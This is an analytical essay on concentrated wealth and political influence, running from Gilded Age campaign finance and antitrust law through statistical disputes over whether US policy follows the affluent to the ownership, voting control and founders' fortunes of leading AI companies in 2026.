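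In the 1896 presidential election, banks and large companies funded the Republican William McKinley against the Democrat William Jennings Bryan. Bankers were horrified by Bryan's plan to expand the money supply with silver, which would have raised prices and made debts easier to repay. McKinley's campaign manager, Mark Hanna, asked banks for a quarter of one percent of their capital, or $2,500 from a bank with $1 million. He raised about $3.5 million, against roughly $600,000 for Bryan. Standard Oil and the banker J. P. Morgan reportedly gave $250,000 each, which together nearly equaled all the money Bryan raised.

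McKinley won by 51 percent to 47. His campaign's money paid for hundreds of millions of pamphlets and may have decided the election. But a depression had begun in 1893 under a Democratic president, which would have hurt Bryan anyway.

### The laws that limited corporate power

Former president Hayes himself came to think wealth had taken over. In 1886 he wrote in his diary that the country had a government "by the corporations, of the corporations and for the corporations", as Klein reports. Congress passed the first important federal law against them the next year.

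| Year | Measure | What it did | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1887 | Interstate Commerce Act | Required fair railway rates, banned rebates and created a federal commission | The Supreme Court denied the commission power to set rates in 1897; Congress granted it in 1906 |
| 1890 | Sherman Act | Outlawed monopolisation and agreements that restrained trade | In 1895 the Court let a sugar company keep about 98 percent of refining |
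| 1907 | Tillman Act | Banned corporate gifts to federal campaigns | Executives could still give their own money, and no agency enforced the ban |
| 1913 | Sixteenth Amendment | Let Congress tax incomes without dividing the tax among states by population | The first top rate was only 7 percent |
| 1913 | Seventeenth Amendment | Let voters elect senators directly | Southern states still kept most black citizens from voting |
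| 1916 | Estate tax | Taxed large inheritances | The first top rate was 10 percent |

Progress was slow and was sometimes reversed. Congress passed an income tax in 1894 and the Supreme Court struck it down a year later, so the country needed a constitutional amendment. The government also used the Sherman Act against unions, including the railway workers who went on strike in 1894 in support of the Pullman company's employees.

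The most famous antitrust victory came in 1911, when the Supreme Court split Standard Oil into 34 companies. By then the company's share of refining had already fallen to about two thirds, largely because of new oil fields in Texas and elsewhere. Rockefeller received shares in each of the new companies and became richer as their prices rose. The break-up reduced one company's power over a market, but the richest 1 percent of Americans still held between 40 and 50 percent of the country's wealth at the end of the 1920s. Their share fell to between 20 and 30 percent by the 1970s.

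### What caused the reversal

Journalists did much to bring about the political reforms. Ida Tarbell's history of Standard Oil, which *McClure's Magazine* serialised from 1902, explained rebates to a mass audience, and a 1906 series in *Cosmopolitan* called "The Treason of the Senate" strengthened the case for electing senators. White, whom Klein interviewed, attributes much of the decline in corruption to less dramatic changes, such as new oversight laws and paying officials salaries instead of a share of the fees they collected.

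Rich people also helped to expose and restrain each other. McComb's lawsuit revealed the Crédit Mobilier scandal, and Hearst, who attacked Standard Oil, had inherited a mining fortune. Merchants who paid high freight rates supported regulation. Even the railways came to want a stricter ban on rebates, because their biggest customers were playing them off against each other, and they got one in 1903.

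Workers had less success at first. Hayes sent federal troops against striking railway workers in 1877, and President Cleveland did the same in the Pullman strike. Farmers, who had more votes than strikers, probably did more to win the early railway laws. Unions became powerful only after 1935, when Congress protected the right to organise. By the mid-1950s about a third of workers outside farming belonged to a union, and their bargaining raised wages while wealth was becoming less concentrated.

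In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that large reductions in inequality have nearly always followed mass warfare, revolution, state collapse or deadly plague, rather than peaceful reform. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), a study of 20 countries over two centuries, the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage find that giving more people the vote did not by itself lead to heavy taxes on the rich. They also find that countries that raised mass armies in the First World War increased their top tax rates far more than countries that did not.

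Their explanation is about fairness. When a government forces ordinary men to fight while factory owners profit from selling weapons, people who favour taxing the rich can argue that wealth should be conscripted too. The top American income tax rate fits this explanation well in wartime. It was 15 percent in 1916, 77 percent in 1918, 25 percent by 1925 and 94 percent in 1944. But it also rose to 63 percent in 1932 and 79 percent in 1936, during a peacetime depression. The crash of 1929 had wiped out many fortunes before these increases.

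These causes depended to very different degrees on the rich needing ordinary people:

| Cause | Did it depend on needing people's work or service? |
|---|---|
| Investigative journalism | Mostly no. It needed readers who could vote, though some stories needed employees willing to leak |
| Splits among the rich | No, but a faction seeking public support needed voters |
| Organised labour | Yes. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers |
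| Mass war mobilisation | Yes. The state needed millions of soldiers and munitions workers |

Journalism also depended on employees. Hearst had Archbold's letters because two junior workers in Archbold's office copied or stole them and sold them to Hearst's newspaper. A company that used machines instead of clerks might have kept the letters secret.

The laws passed between 1887 and 1913 are therefore encouraging, because people won them mainly with votes, newspapers and lawsuits. The later fall in the richest people's share of wealth owed more to workers and soldiers, so it is a weaker guide to what voters could achieve if nobody needed either. Scheve and Stasavage already doubt that war will justify high taxes on the rich again. They argue that railways made mass armies possible by moving and feeding millions of men, and that precision weapons have since made such armies less useful.

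### Kurz's theory of two Gilded Ages

In an essay for Project Syndicate, the Stanford economist Mordecai Kurz offers one explanation for both the old fortunes and the new ones. He argues that competition over technology, unlike competition over price, leaves only one or a few winners. A winner can then protect its lead by buying rivals, collecting patents and updating its products. If the government does nothing, market power becomes permanent, and the owners grow rich and use their wealth in politics.

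Kurz measures market power by dividing a company's income into wages, a normal return on capital, and the remainder, which he counts as monopoly profit. By his estimate, monopoly profit reached 31 percent of American corporate income in the first Gilded Age, which he dates from 1870 to 1914, and has reached about 25 percent in the second, which he dates from 1981. He thinks antitrust enforcement and the New Deal kept it down between the two periods, and he concludes that policy as well as technology decides whether innovation leads to oligarchy.

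Kurz's percentages are less certain than they look, because monopoly profit depends on what counts as a normal return on capital. Suppose a company has an income of $100 million, pays $60 million in wages and uses capital worth $200 million. If investors require a 5 percent return, capital gets $10 million and the monopoly profit is $30 million. If the business is risky and they require 10 percent, the monopoly profit drops to $20 million. It would fall further if capital included the know-how and software that the accounts leave out.

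A more serious criticism is that much of the new wealth did not come from technology. Krugman (2025) estimates that the richest few thousand Americans own about the same share of the country's wealth as their counterparts did around 1900. But he attributes most of the growth in extreme fortunes between the mid-1980s and the mid-2010s to finance. Investors bought companies with borrowed money and raised profits partly by cutting wages and benefits. They could do this without inventing anything or monopolising a market.

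Kurz's theory also has trouble explaining the first Gilded Age. He notes that more than 2,000 firms merged into 157 between 1895 and 1904, but many of them made ordinary goods such as sugar and whiskey, and Standard Oil owed much of its early lead to freight deals. His theory fits the period since the early 2010s best. Krugman agrees that most of the largest recent fortunes come from technology companies that are close to being monopolies, since people use their products partly because others do.

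## Statistical studies: how far policy follows the wishes of the rich

Letters and lawsuits can show that Standard Oil paid a senator, but not how often money changed a law. Political scientists try to measure this by comparing what richer and poorer people want with what the government then does. They use the term responsiveness for how much more likely a policy is to become law when more of a group supports it.

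### Gilens and Page's finding

The best-known data come from Martin Gilens, then at Princeton. He and his assistants collected 1,779 questions from national polls between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular change in federal policy. They estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, and checked whether the government made the change within four years, which it did about a third of the time. They also recorded the positions of 43 prominent interest groups.

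In 2014 Gilens and Benjamin Page of Northwestern University analysed these data with regression, which estimates how much each factor contributes to an outcome when the others are held constant. In separate regressions, the wishes of average citizens (the 50th income percentile) predicted policy quite well, with a weight of 0.64, and those of the affluent (the 90th percentile) had a weight of 0.81. When Gilens and Page put both groups and the interest groups into one regression, the weights were 0.76 for the affluent, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for average citizens. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence, and get what they want mainly when richer people or organised interests want it too. Newspapers reported that the United States was an oligarchy, though Gilens and Page had not put it that way.

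### Two groups that want nearly the same things

Across the 1,779 policies, support among average citizens and support among the affluent correlate at 0.94, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall in perfect step. If support varies equally widely in both groups, their disagreements account for only 3 percent of all the variation, since (1 − 0.94)/2 = 0.03. Only these disagreements can show whom the government follows, so it is hard to separate the influence of the two groups.

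A high correlation makes the estimates less precise but doesn't bias them, while errors in the polling figures can bias them heavily. An uncorrected regression gave average citizens a weight of −0.93 and the affluent 1.66, as if the government tended to do the opposite of what most people wanted. Gilens and Page called this implausible and blamed errors that affect both groups at once, such as those caused by a question's wording. By comparing similar questions from the same year, they estimated that shared errors produced 17 percent of the overlap between the two groups, and they removed that share.

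The famous 0.03 therefore depends on a correction. The political scientist Peter Enns tried others in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (2026), using error estimates that Gilens himself had published:

| Errors corrected | Average citizens | Affluent | Interest groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared errors, as in the original | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
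| Random errors in each group's figures | 0.98 | −0.18 | 0.55 |
| Both | −10.02 | 11.14 | 0.45 |

Correcting for random errors makes average citizens look dominant, and correcting for both kinds of error gives nonsensical results. Only the weight for interest groups stays about the same, so that part of the 2014 finding is more reliable. Enns also thinks that 17 percent is too high, because people can have good reasons to answer similar questions differently. For example, in every income group, support for making privacy violations a crime was at least 13 points higher than support for penalties that could put companies out of business.

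An earlier critic, Omar Bashir, tested the method on simulated data in 2015. He gave average citizens a true weight of 0.41, more than half that of the affluent, and the method still estimated their weight at roughly zero in over a fifth of his trials. Gilens replied that Bashir had generated about 50,000 data sets and kept only 5 percent of them, in which average citizens happened to look weak. Without this filtering and a step that shrank all the weights, the estimate was roughly zero less than 1 percent of the time. Gilens seems to have won that argument, but both men took the 17 percent correction as given, so their exchange doesn't address Enns's criticism.

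### Who wins the disagreements

A simpler approach is to look at policies that one group favoured and the other opposed, and count how often each group got its way. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien did this with Gilens's data in 2017. *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* (Elkjær and Klitgaard, 2021) reports that the 2017 study found the middle and the affluent on opposite sides of only about one policy in ten. The affluent won 53 percent of those disputes and the middle 47 percent. Bashir had found the same 47 percent for the middle in 185 cases. With so few cases, chance alone could move his figure about seven points either way, so the two groups could be equally likely to win.

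Average citizens' 47 percent win rate could also hide some bias. The government usually leaves things as they are, and in these disputes average citizens were more likely than the affluent to want that. Suppose they defended the status quo in 60 percent of the disputes, the status quo won two thirds of the time, and nobody's wishes made any difference. Average citizens would still have won 53 percent, so 47 percent would be slightly less than they would have won with no influence.

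Gilens objected to counting wins in this way. In *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, his 2015 response to earlier work by Enns, he distinguished having influence from getting your way because someone influential agrees with you. Enns answered in *Reconsidering the Middle* that the practical difference was small. Gilens had found that the affluent were twice as likely to get policies they strongly favoured, but that finding came from 5.1 percent of the data. Treating the middle equally on those policies would have changed about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004.

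The count treats every policy alike, but twenty laws could matter a great deal if they were tax laws. Gilens's distinction also matters for predictions about AI. People who get their way only because the rich agree with them would lose out once the two groups' interests diverged, which might well happen if the rich owned the machines that had replaced other people's jobs.

### Enns and Simpson's paradox

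In his book *Affluence and Influence* (2012), Gilens tried to avoid the correlation between income groups' preferences by keeping only policies on which two groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. For the 723 policies on which the poor (the 10th percentile) and the affluent differed this much, estimated responsiveness was 0.02 to the poor and 0.46 to the affluent. A similar comparison gave −0.01 for the middle and 0.47 for the affluent. Other researchers copied the method, which is the "seemingly innocuous" choice in Enns's title.

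A made-up example with four policies shows what can go wrong:

| Policy | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which the affluent like more | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| B, which the affluent like more | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| C, which the poor like more | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| D, which the poor like more | 80% | 60% | 30% |

Within each pair of policies, A and B or C and D, 40 points more support from the poor goes with a 10-point higher chance of adoption, and the same is true of the affluent. But a single line fitted through all four policies is exactly flat for the poor, as if their support did nothing. For the affluent, 40 points more support appears to add 16 points to the chance of adoption. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears or reverses in the combined data. It happens here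 because A and B are more likely to be adopted for some other reason, and the poor happen to like them less than C and D.

Enns found the same structure in the real data. He then simulated 1,000 data sets in which the poor and the affluent had equal influence, and applied Gilens's method to them. The typical result was −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost exactly what Gilens had reported.

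He also reanalysed the real policies in two ways. First, he matched policies so that those the affluent liked more than the other group did had the same spread of support as those they liked less. Responsiveness to the poor rose from 0.02 to 0.44, while responsiveness to the affluent fell to 0.31. Second, he kept all 723 policies and added a term for whether the affluent supported the policy more than the other group did, which gave 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent. The evidence that policy responds to the middle is weaker. Matching gave a clear positive result, but the estimate with the added term was 0.25, which could be due to chance.

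Enns points out that the 10-point rule leads to other strange conclusions. Researchers who applied it to men and women found that policy ignored women's wishes or even went against them. By the same method, the government appears to have ignored both Democrats and independents for more than two decades.

None of this proves that the government responds to the poor. When Enns simulated a government that followed only the affluent, his matching method still produced a responsiveness of 0.31 to the poor, because the two groups want such similar things. He concludes that we cannot tell from Gilens's data which income group the government follows.

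Enns thinks the data show that policy responds to the public as a whole. When he put the general public and interest groups into one regression, on a common scale, the weights were 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups such as unions. (The difference between the public's weight and that of business groups could be due to chance.) But the general public's preferences correlate at 0.95 with those of the affluent, so a government that obeyed only the affluent would produce much the same result.

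### What advantage is left

One difference between the groups remains in the reanalysis. Policies that the affluent liked more than the poor did were more likely to become law, even at the same level of support. Based on the estimates Enns reports, a policy that half of the affluent supported had about a 38 percent chance of adoption if the poor liked it less, and about a 24 percent chance if the poor liked it more.

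Enns doubts that this is an advantage for the affluent. In 1986, only 17 percent of them and 6 percent of the poor supported a $700 million cut to Medicare, the health programme for older Americans. By the pattern in the data, this cut was more likely to be adopted than a proposal supported by 17 percent of the affluent and 30 percent of the poor. But 83 percent of the affluent opposed the cut, so its better chance of adoption hardly benefited them.

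In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman pressed Enns on whether the old conclusion was so wrong. Enns replied that many people had taken the claim of zero influence literally, which suggests that voters can do nothing. He also thought it absurd to imagine politicians checking which income group likes a bill more, and suggested that the gap must instead come from something else, such as organised interests, the very rich, or politicians' own views. In a comment on Enns's paper, the political theorist Terry Bouricius made the related suggestion that nearly all members of Congress are in the top tenth and may share its preferences.

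Among policies equally popular with the affluent, those that the poor liked more were less likely to pass. This may be because the poor tend to favour expensive new programmes, which are hard to pass whoever wants them. Or politicians may favour the affluent, with Enns's added term absorbing some of the effect. A government that followed only the affluent would also adopt more of the policies the affluent liked better, at any given level of support among the poor. The data don't separate these explanations, so the claim of "almost no influence" is too strong and the claim of "equal influence" is unproven.

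### The pattern in other democracies

Elkjær and Klitgaard's review covers 1,163 estimates from 25 studies in the United States and other rich democracies. The estimates suggest that policy follows the preferences of the rich more closely, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the method. It is much larger when researchers put several income groups into one regression than when they analyse each group separately, as one would expect if the correlation between the groups' preferences were distorting the results. Adding more estimates doesn't make the finding more reliable if many of them share the same flaw. For example, *Unequal Responsiveness and Government Partisanship in Northwest Europe* (Mathisen, Schakel and colleagues, 2021) found that policy in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden fits the wishes of the affluent much better, but it used Gilens's strategy.

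Two of the review's results count against the idea that campaign money explains the difference. The rich would presumably spend mainly to influence economic policy, yet the difference is no larger there than in other policy areas. The difference is also smaller in the United States than in other developed democracies, most of which restrict private campaign money more.

Persson and Sundell (2023), in *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, relied mainly on a simpler measure. They took about 3,000 policy proposals from surveys in 30 European countries over nearly 40 years and checked how often the outcome matched what people wanted. It matched the preferences of low-income people 53.7 percent of the time and those of high-income people 57.1 percent, a difference of about three proposals in every hundred. Because this measure doesn't try to separate the two groups' influence, the high correlation between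 their preferences is less of a problem, but the measure also can't show that the rich caused the outcomes they liked.

Persson and Sundell tested whether the gap was wider in countries with more economic inequality, no campaign finance rules, weaker unions or lower turnout. They found no systematic link with any of the four. In a later study of nearly 300,000 people, they examine voting as a possible source of the gap. If richer voters more often choose parties that deliver what they want, some of the gap could arise without any donations or lobbying.

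### From the top tenth to billionaires

The "affluent" in Gilens's data are not very rich. In 2022 an American household at the 90th percentile had an income of about $155,000. Enns points out that two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn that much together. Page and Gilens suspected that much of the influence they had detected belonged to multimillionaires and billionaires. They can be right only if the top tenth's preferences are a good guide to those of the very rich.

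Page and fellow political scientists Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright surveyed wealthy people in the Chicago area whose median wealth was $7.5 million. Enns calculates that their answers across 66 policy questions correlate with the general public's at only 0.67. If both this figure and the 0.94 correlation between the top tenth and average citizens in Gilens's data hold nationally, the correlation between the top tenth and the very rich must be between about 0.38 and 0.88. The top tenth could therefore be a fair or a poor stand-in for the very rich, but they resemble average citizens more. Even the Chicago survey mostly missed billionaires, since a billion dollars is 133 times the median wealth of its respondents.

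Billionaires' spending on politics is easier to measure. By a *New York Times* count, 300 billionaire families gave 19 percent of all contributions in the 2024 federal elections, up from a billionaire share of 0.3 percent before 2010. Court rulings in 2010 allowed super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Groups funded by the AI industry used super PACs in the 2026 midterms.

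Political spending does not always get results, and donors may give to politicians who already agree with them. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman avoided this problem with a field experiment published in 2015. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill. All the attendees would be campaign donors, but the researchers randomly chose whether the request called them "local campaign donors" or "local constituents". When the request mentioned donors, 12.5 percent of offices offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4 percent when it mentioned only constituents. The exact ratio is uncertain because there were only about a dozen such meetings. Still, because the wording was random, the donors' existing friendships or opinions are unlikely to explain the difference.

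Studies of how legislators vote, rather than whom they meet, have mostly found that contributions have small effects. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 of these studies in 2003. In roughly three quarters, contributions had no statistically significant effect on votes, or had the opposite effect from the one expected. They also pointed out how small the sums were. In the 2000 elections, defence firms and their employees gave about $10.6 million, less than 0.01 percent of what the government spent on defence contracts that year. If donations that small could buy contracts, firms would presumably give far more. In 2020 Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch compared companies whose favoured candidates had narrowly won with companies whose candidates had narrowly lost. A favoured candidate's win did not noticeably raise a company's share price.

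These results count against the idea that an ordinary corporate donation buys a vote. They are weaker evidence about a billionaire who can put $100 million into a super PAC, because most of the studies cover donations that the law capped at a few thousand dollars per candidate, and a legislator can easily replace a donor of that size. A threat to fund an opponent might also work without the donor spending anything, and contribution records would not show it. Studies of votes also leave out bills that never reach a vote, such as the railway-rate bill that Oakes Ames wanted to stop.

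## Company records: who owns and controls the leading AI firms

Two of the leading American AI companies sold shares to the public for the first time in 2026, SpaceX in June and Anthropic in November. A company that goes public must disclose who owns it and how the votes are divided. One can't be inferred from the other, because the people with most of the votes often own a small part of the company.

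| Company | Who has the votes | Who can remove the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | All shareholders, one vote per share | The board |
| Alphabet (Google) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, just over half | The board, which Page and Brin can replace |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, about 60% | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace |
| SpaceX (with xAI) | Elon Musk, about 80% or more | Only Musk |
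| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation appoints the board | The board |
| Anthropic | A trust elects four of seven directors; the founders control the vote for the other three | The board |

### Shares with ten votes

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors hire and fire the chief executive. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that run advanced AI, works this way. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, owns less than 4 percent of the company, so the other shareholders could elect a board that would replace him.

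Many founders avoid this risk by keeping shares with extra votes. According to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026), Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta but has 60 percent of the votes. His shares carry ten votes each, so for every 100 Meta shares, he has 130 votes and everyone else has about 87. Meta's directors could dismiss him, but he could then use his votes to dismiss them. At Alphabet, Page and Brin no longer run the company, but their ten-vote shares gave them a little over half the votes at the end of 2024.

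Musk has gone further at SpaceX, which took over his AI company xAI, and with it the social network X, in February 2026. investingLive (2026) reports that before the listing he held 93.6 percent of the ten-vote shares and 85.1 percent of all votes. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) puts his share of the votes at 79 percent and his equity at about 42 percent. The difference hardly matters, because under SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) the ten-vote shareholders elect most of the board by themselves. Wang and Binnie of Reuters reported in April that only those shareholders can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, so his removal would require his own votes.

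No other shareholder can overturn Musk at SpaceX. In 2024 he asked for about 25 percent of the votes at Tesla, which he described as "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned".

Extra votes for founders are becoming common. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 41 percent of American companies going public in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years. *Here's a Way to Stop Silicon Valley Megalomania* (Cooper, 2026) calls such shares a fraud on the public market. But buyers know the terms, and since 1980, technology companies that listed with several share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. This may only mean that the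 founders of the most sought-after companies can demand the most votes. Good returns also address only the concerns of investors, and people who own no shares have no vote under either arrangement.

### OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI and Anthropic have each given an important say in the company to people who are not supposed to profit from it. Both are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits, the interests of the people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. In Delaware, where both are registered, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so the duty gives the public no direct power.

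When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft received 27 percent of the company, according to Fortune (2025). The American Bazaar reports that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept 26 percent, while employees and other investors had 47 percent. Later fundraising has probably reduced these stakes. The foundation controls the company through its right to appoint and remove directors, who can dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman.

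OpenAI's directors have tried this once. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board, which then governed the company directly, dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then lost their seats. The board had the legal right to fire its chief executive, but it could not run the company without the staff. (This is also a case of workers having leverage because a company needed them, though they used it to protect the boss.)

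Anthropic's arrangement is more complicated. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five kinds of share:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
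| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that together these make up roughly a tenth of the company. The single Class F share gives the founders a lasting majority of the general vote. It lapses only if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. If most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes.

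The general vote fills three of the seven seats on Anthropic's board, and the trust elects the other four directors. Those four could in principle dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, although one of their seats is subject to an additional approval requirement (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely.

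The trustees, who include former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, have no financial stake in Anthropic, which removes one motive for misusing their position. But existing trustees choose new ones, and trustees may renew their one-year terms without limit. The trust can therefore check the founders without answering to anyone outside the company. Nobody has yet tested the trust by trying to remove a chief executive.

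### The largest fortunes

InternetUA's *Ілон Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026) gives *Forbes* magazine's estimates for 1 December 2026. These are the largest fortunes with a close link to AI:

| Person | Main source of wealth | Fortune |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | SpaceX, Tesla | $890 billion |
| Jeff Bezos | Amazon | $377 billion |
| Larry Page | Google | $244 billion |
| Sergey Brin | Google | $225 billion |
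| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | $218 billion |
| Michael Dell | Dell Technologies | $194 billion |
| Larry Ellison | Oracle | $150 billion |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | $133 billion |

These fortunes rise and fall with share prices. Musk became the first trillionaire in June, when SpaceX listed, according to AP's *Elon Musk's $1 trillion fortune* (2026). His fortune then fell below $1 trillion. On 5 October it rose by $65 billion, to $1.04 trillion by Bloomberg's estimate, according to The Straits Times' *Musk is a trillionaire again as SpaceX claws back post-IPO slump* (2026). Huang lost $44 billion in November, when Nvidia's shares fell 25 percent.

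Anthropic's founders are much less wealthy, but their wealth has grown faster. In January, *Forbes* estimated that each was worth $3.7 billion. At the closing price on 20 November, 240 million shares were worth about $21 billion.

Amodei made the best-known historical comparison in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He put John D. Rockefeller's fortune at about 2 percent of American output in Rockefeller's day and pointed out that Musk's, then nearly $700 billion, was already a larger share of today's output. Fore (2026) repeats the comparison in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* without checking it.

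Rockefeller's biographer Ron Chernow estimates that Rockefeller's wealth peaked at $900 million in 1913, while another common estimate is $1.4 billion at his death in 1937.

| | Fortune | US output in a year (approximate) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockefeller, 1913 | $0.9 billion | $39 billion | 2.3% |
| Rockefeller, 1937 | $1.4 billion | $92 billion | 1.5% |
| Musk, January 2026 | $700 billion | $31 trillion | 2.3% |
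| Musk, December 2026 | $890 billion | $32 trillion | 2.8% |

Amodei's figure of 2 percent is a reasonable middle estimate. If Chernow is right about 1913, Musk and Rockefeller were roughly equal in January, and Musk has since moved ahead.

The comparison sets a fortune built up over decades against a single year's output. MarketWatch's *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again* (2026) does the same when it ranks Musk against national economies. Comparing a fortune with everybody else's wealth would be more natural. American households now own assets worth nearly six years of output, compared with perhaps four in 1913. On that basis, Rockefeller had around 0.6 percent of the country's wealth and Musk has around 0.5 percent. Musk is therefore somewhat richer than Rockefeller relative to annual output, but slightly poorer relative to the country's wealth. His fortune is extreme but not clearly unprecedented.

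The fortune also comes only partly from AI, since rockets, satellites and cars produced much of it. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX's AI division lost money in the first quarter of the year, so investors are paying for profits they expect later.

### How much of the rise comes from AI

Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, cites a *Financial Times* estimate that investment in AI added about $550 billion to the wealth of American technology billionaires in 2025. Fore cites the charity Oxfam's figure that the wealth of all the world's billionaires rose 16 percent that year to $18.3 trillion, an increase of about $2.5 trillion. Those AI gains would account for a little over a fifth of the increase.

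The true share could be higher, because billionaires outside technology and outside America also own AI shares. It could be lower if some of the technology companies would have gained value without AI. By late 2026 the bank UBS counted 3,302 billionaires with a combined wealth of about $20 trillion, and Haber's *12 milyarder 4 milyardan fazla insandan zengin! Servetleri 20 trilyon dolara dayandı* (2026) attributes the growth to AI and large stock market listings. Even so, most of the wealth at the top existed before the AI boom.

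Economists also disagree about which rich people matter. Krugman concentrates on the few thousand largest fortunes and the political power they bring. Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick focus on people who are rich but not among the very richest. With Matthew Smith and Danny Yagan, they linked the tax records of 11 million American firms to their owners and found that many top earners are working-age owners of medium-sized private businesses, such as car dealerships, drinks distributors and medical practices. When an owner retired or died young, the firm's profit fell by about three quarters. The economists concluded that most of this income depends on the owner's own skills and contacts.

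Both views can be right, since they answer different questions. The merely rich are far more numerous, so they matter a great deal for total inequality and tax revenue, but car dealers and others like them don't control the leading AI companies. If AI could do the work of a specialist doctor or a well-connected distributor, the merely rich would lose much of their income, while shareholders in the AI companies would gain. The country would then have fewer moderately rich families with the means to oppose the billionaires.

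### Access to government

Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 elections and then served briefly in the Trump administration. He joined in January 2025 as an unpaid adviser and became the public face of the Department of Government Efficiency. Its staff gained access to federal payment and personnel systems, cancelled contracts and grants, and helped close most of the foreign aid agency USAID. Meanwhile, Musk's companies held large federal contracts and were regulated by some of the agencies he was cutting.

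The White House told a court that Musk had no authority to make decisions himself. In March a federal judge found that he had probably exercised powers that the Constitution reserves for properly appointed officers, but an appeals court put that ruling on hold. Musk left at the end of May. Within days he and Trump quarrelled in public over a tax and spending bill, and Trump suggested cancelling his companies' contracts. Congress passed the bill despite Musk's opposition. Musk's money had helped him get into government, but he could stay only as long as the president wanted him.

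Leaders of AI companies also joined heads of government for a working lunch on AI in June 2026, when the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met at Évian-les-Bains in France. Ya Libnan's *New global order* (2026) describes Trump sitting between Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, between Amodei and Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce. It concludes that the executives were treated as the leaders' peers. *The Oligarchy Problem in American Foreign Policy* (Sitaraman, 2026) warns that concentrated wealth can corrupt a country's dealings abroad as well as its democracy at home.

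A seat at the lunch shows that an executive has access to political leaders, but not that he has influence over them or is their equal. The week before, the Trump administration had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, citing an unspecified security concern. Chan (2026) reports in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* that Anthropic had to withdraw the models from all its customers. The Anthropic executive sitting next to Macron therefore could not sell his company's best product in France without Washington's permission. Chan also lists among those due to attend the heads of smaller companies from Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Britain, whose governments hoped to depend less on the American companies.

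Governments sometimes lose such disputes. *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that in August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that the Department of War had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by designating it a supply-chain risk. An AI company can challenge the state in court much as any other company can, but for now it also has to obey the state's orders.

### Rivals, debts and other people's money

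None of the six companies dominates AI as Standard Oil dominated refining. They compete with each other and with downloadable models that are only months behind, but they also own parts of one another. Zinner reports that after Anthropic's listing, Amazon held 14.6 percent of it and Google 13.4 percent, although both sell competing models. Seven companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the public one. Microsoft also owns a large part of OpenAI.

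Some AI firms buy from their rivals. Anthropic has a contract to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). This comes to $15 billion a year, equal to about 80 percent of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. These ties give each company a reason to want the others to do well. Like the railways of the 1870s, they may compete for customers and still agree about regulation.

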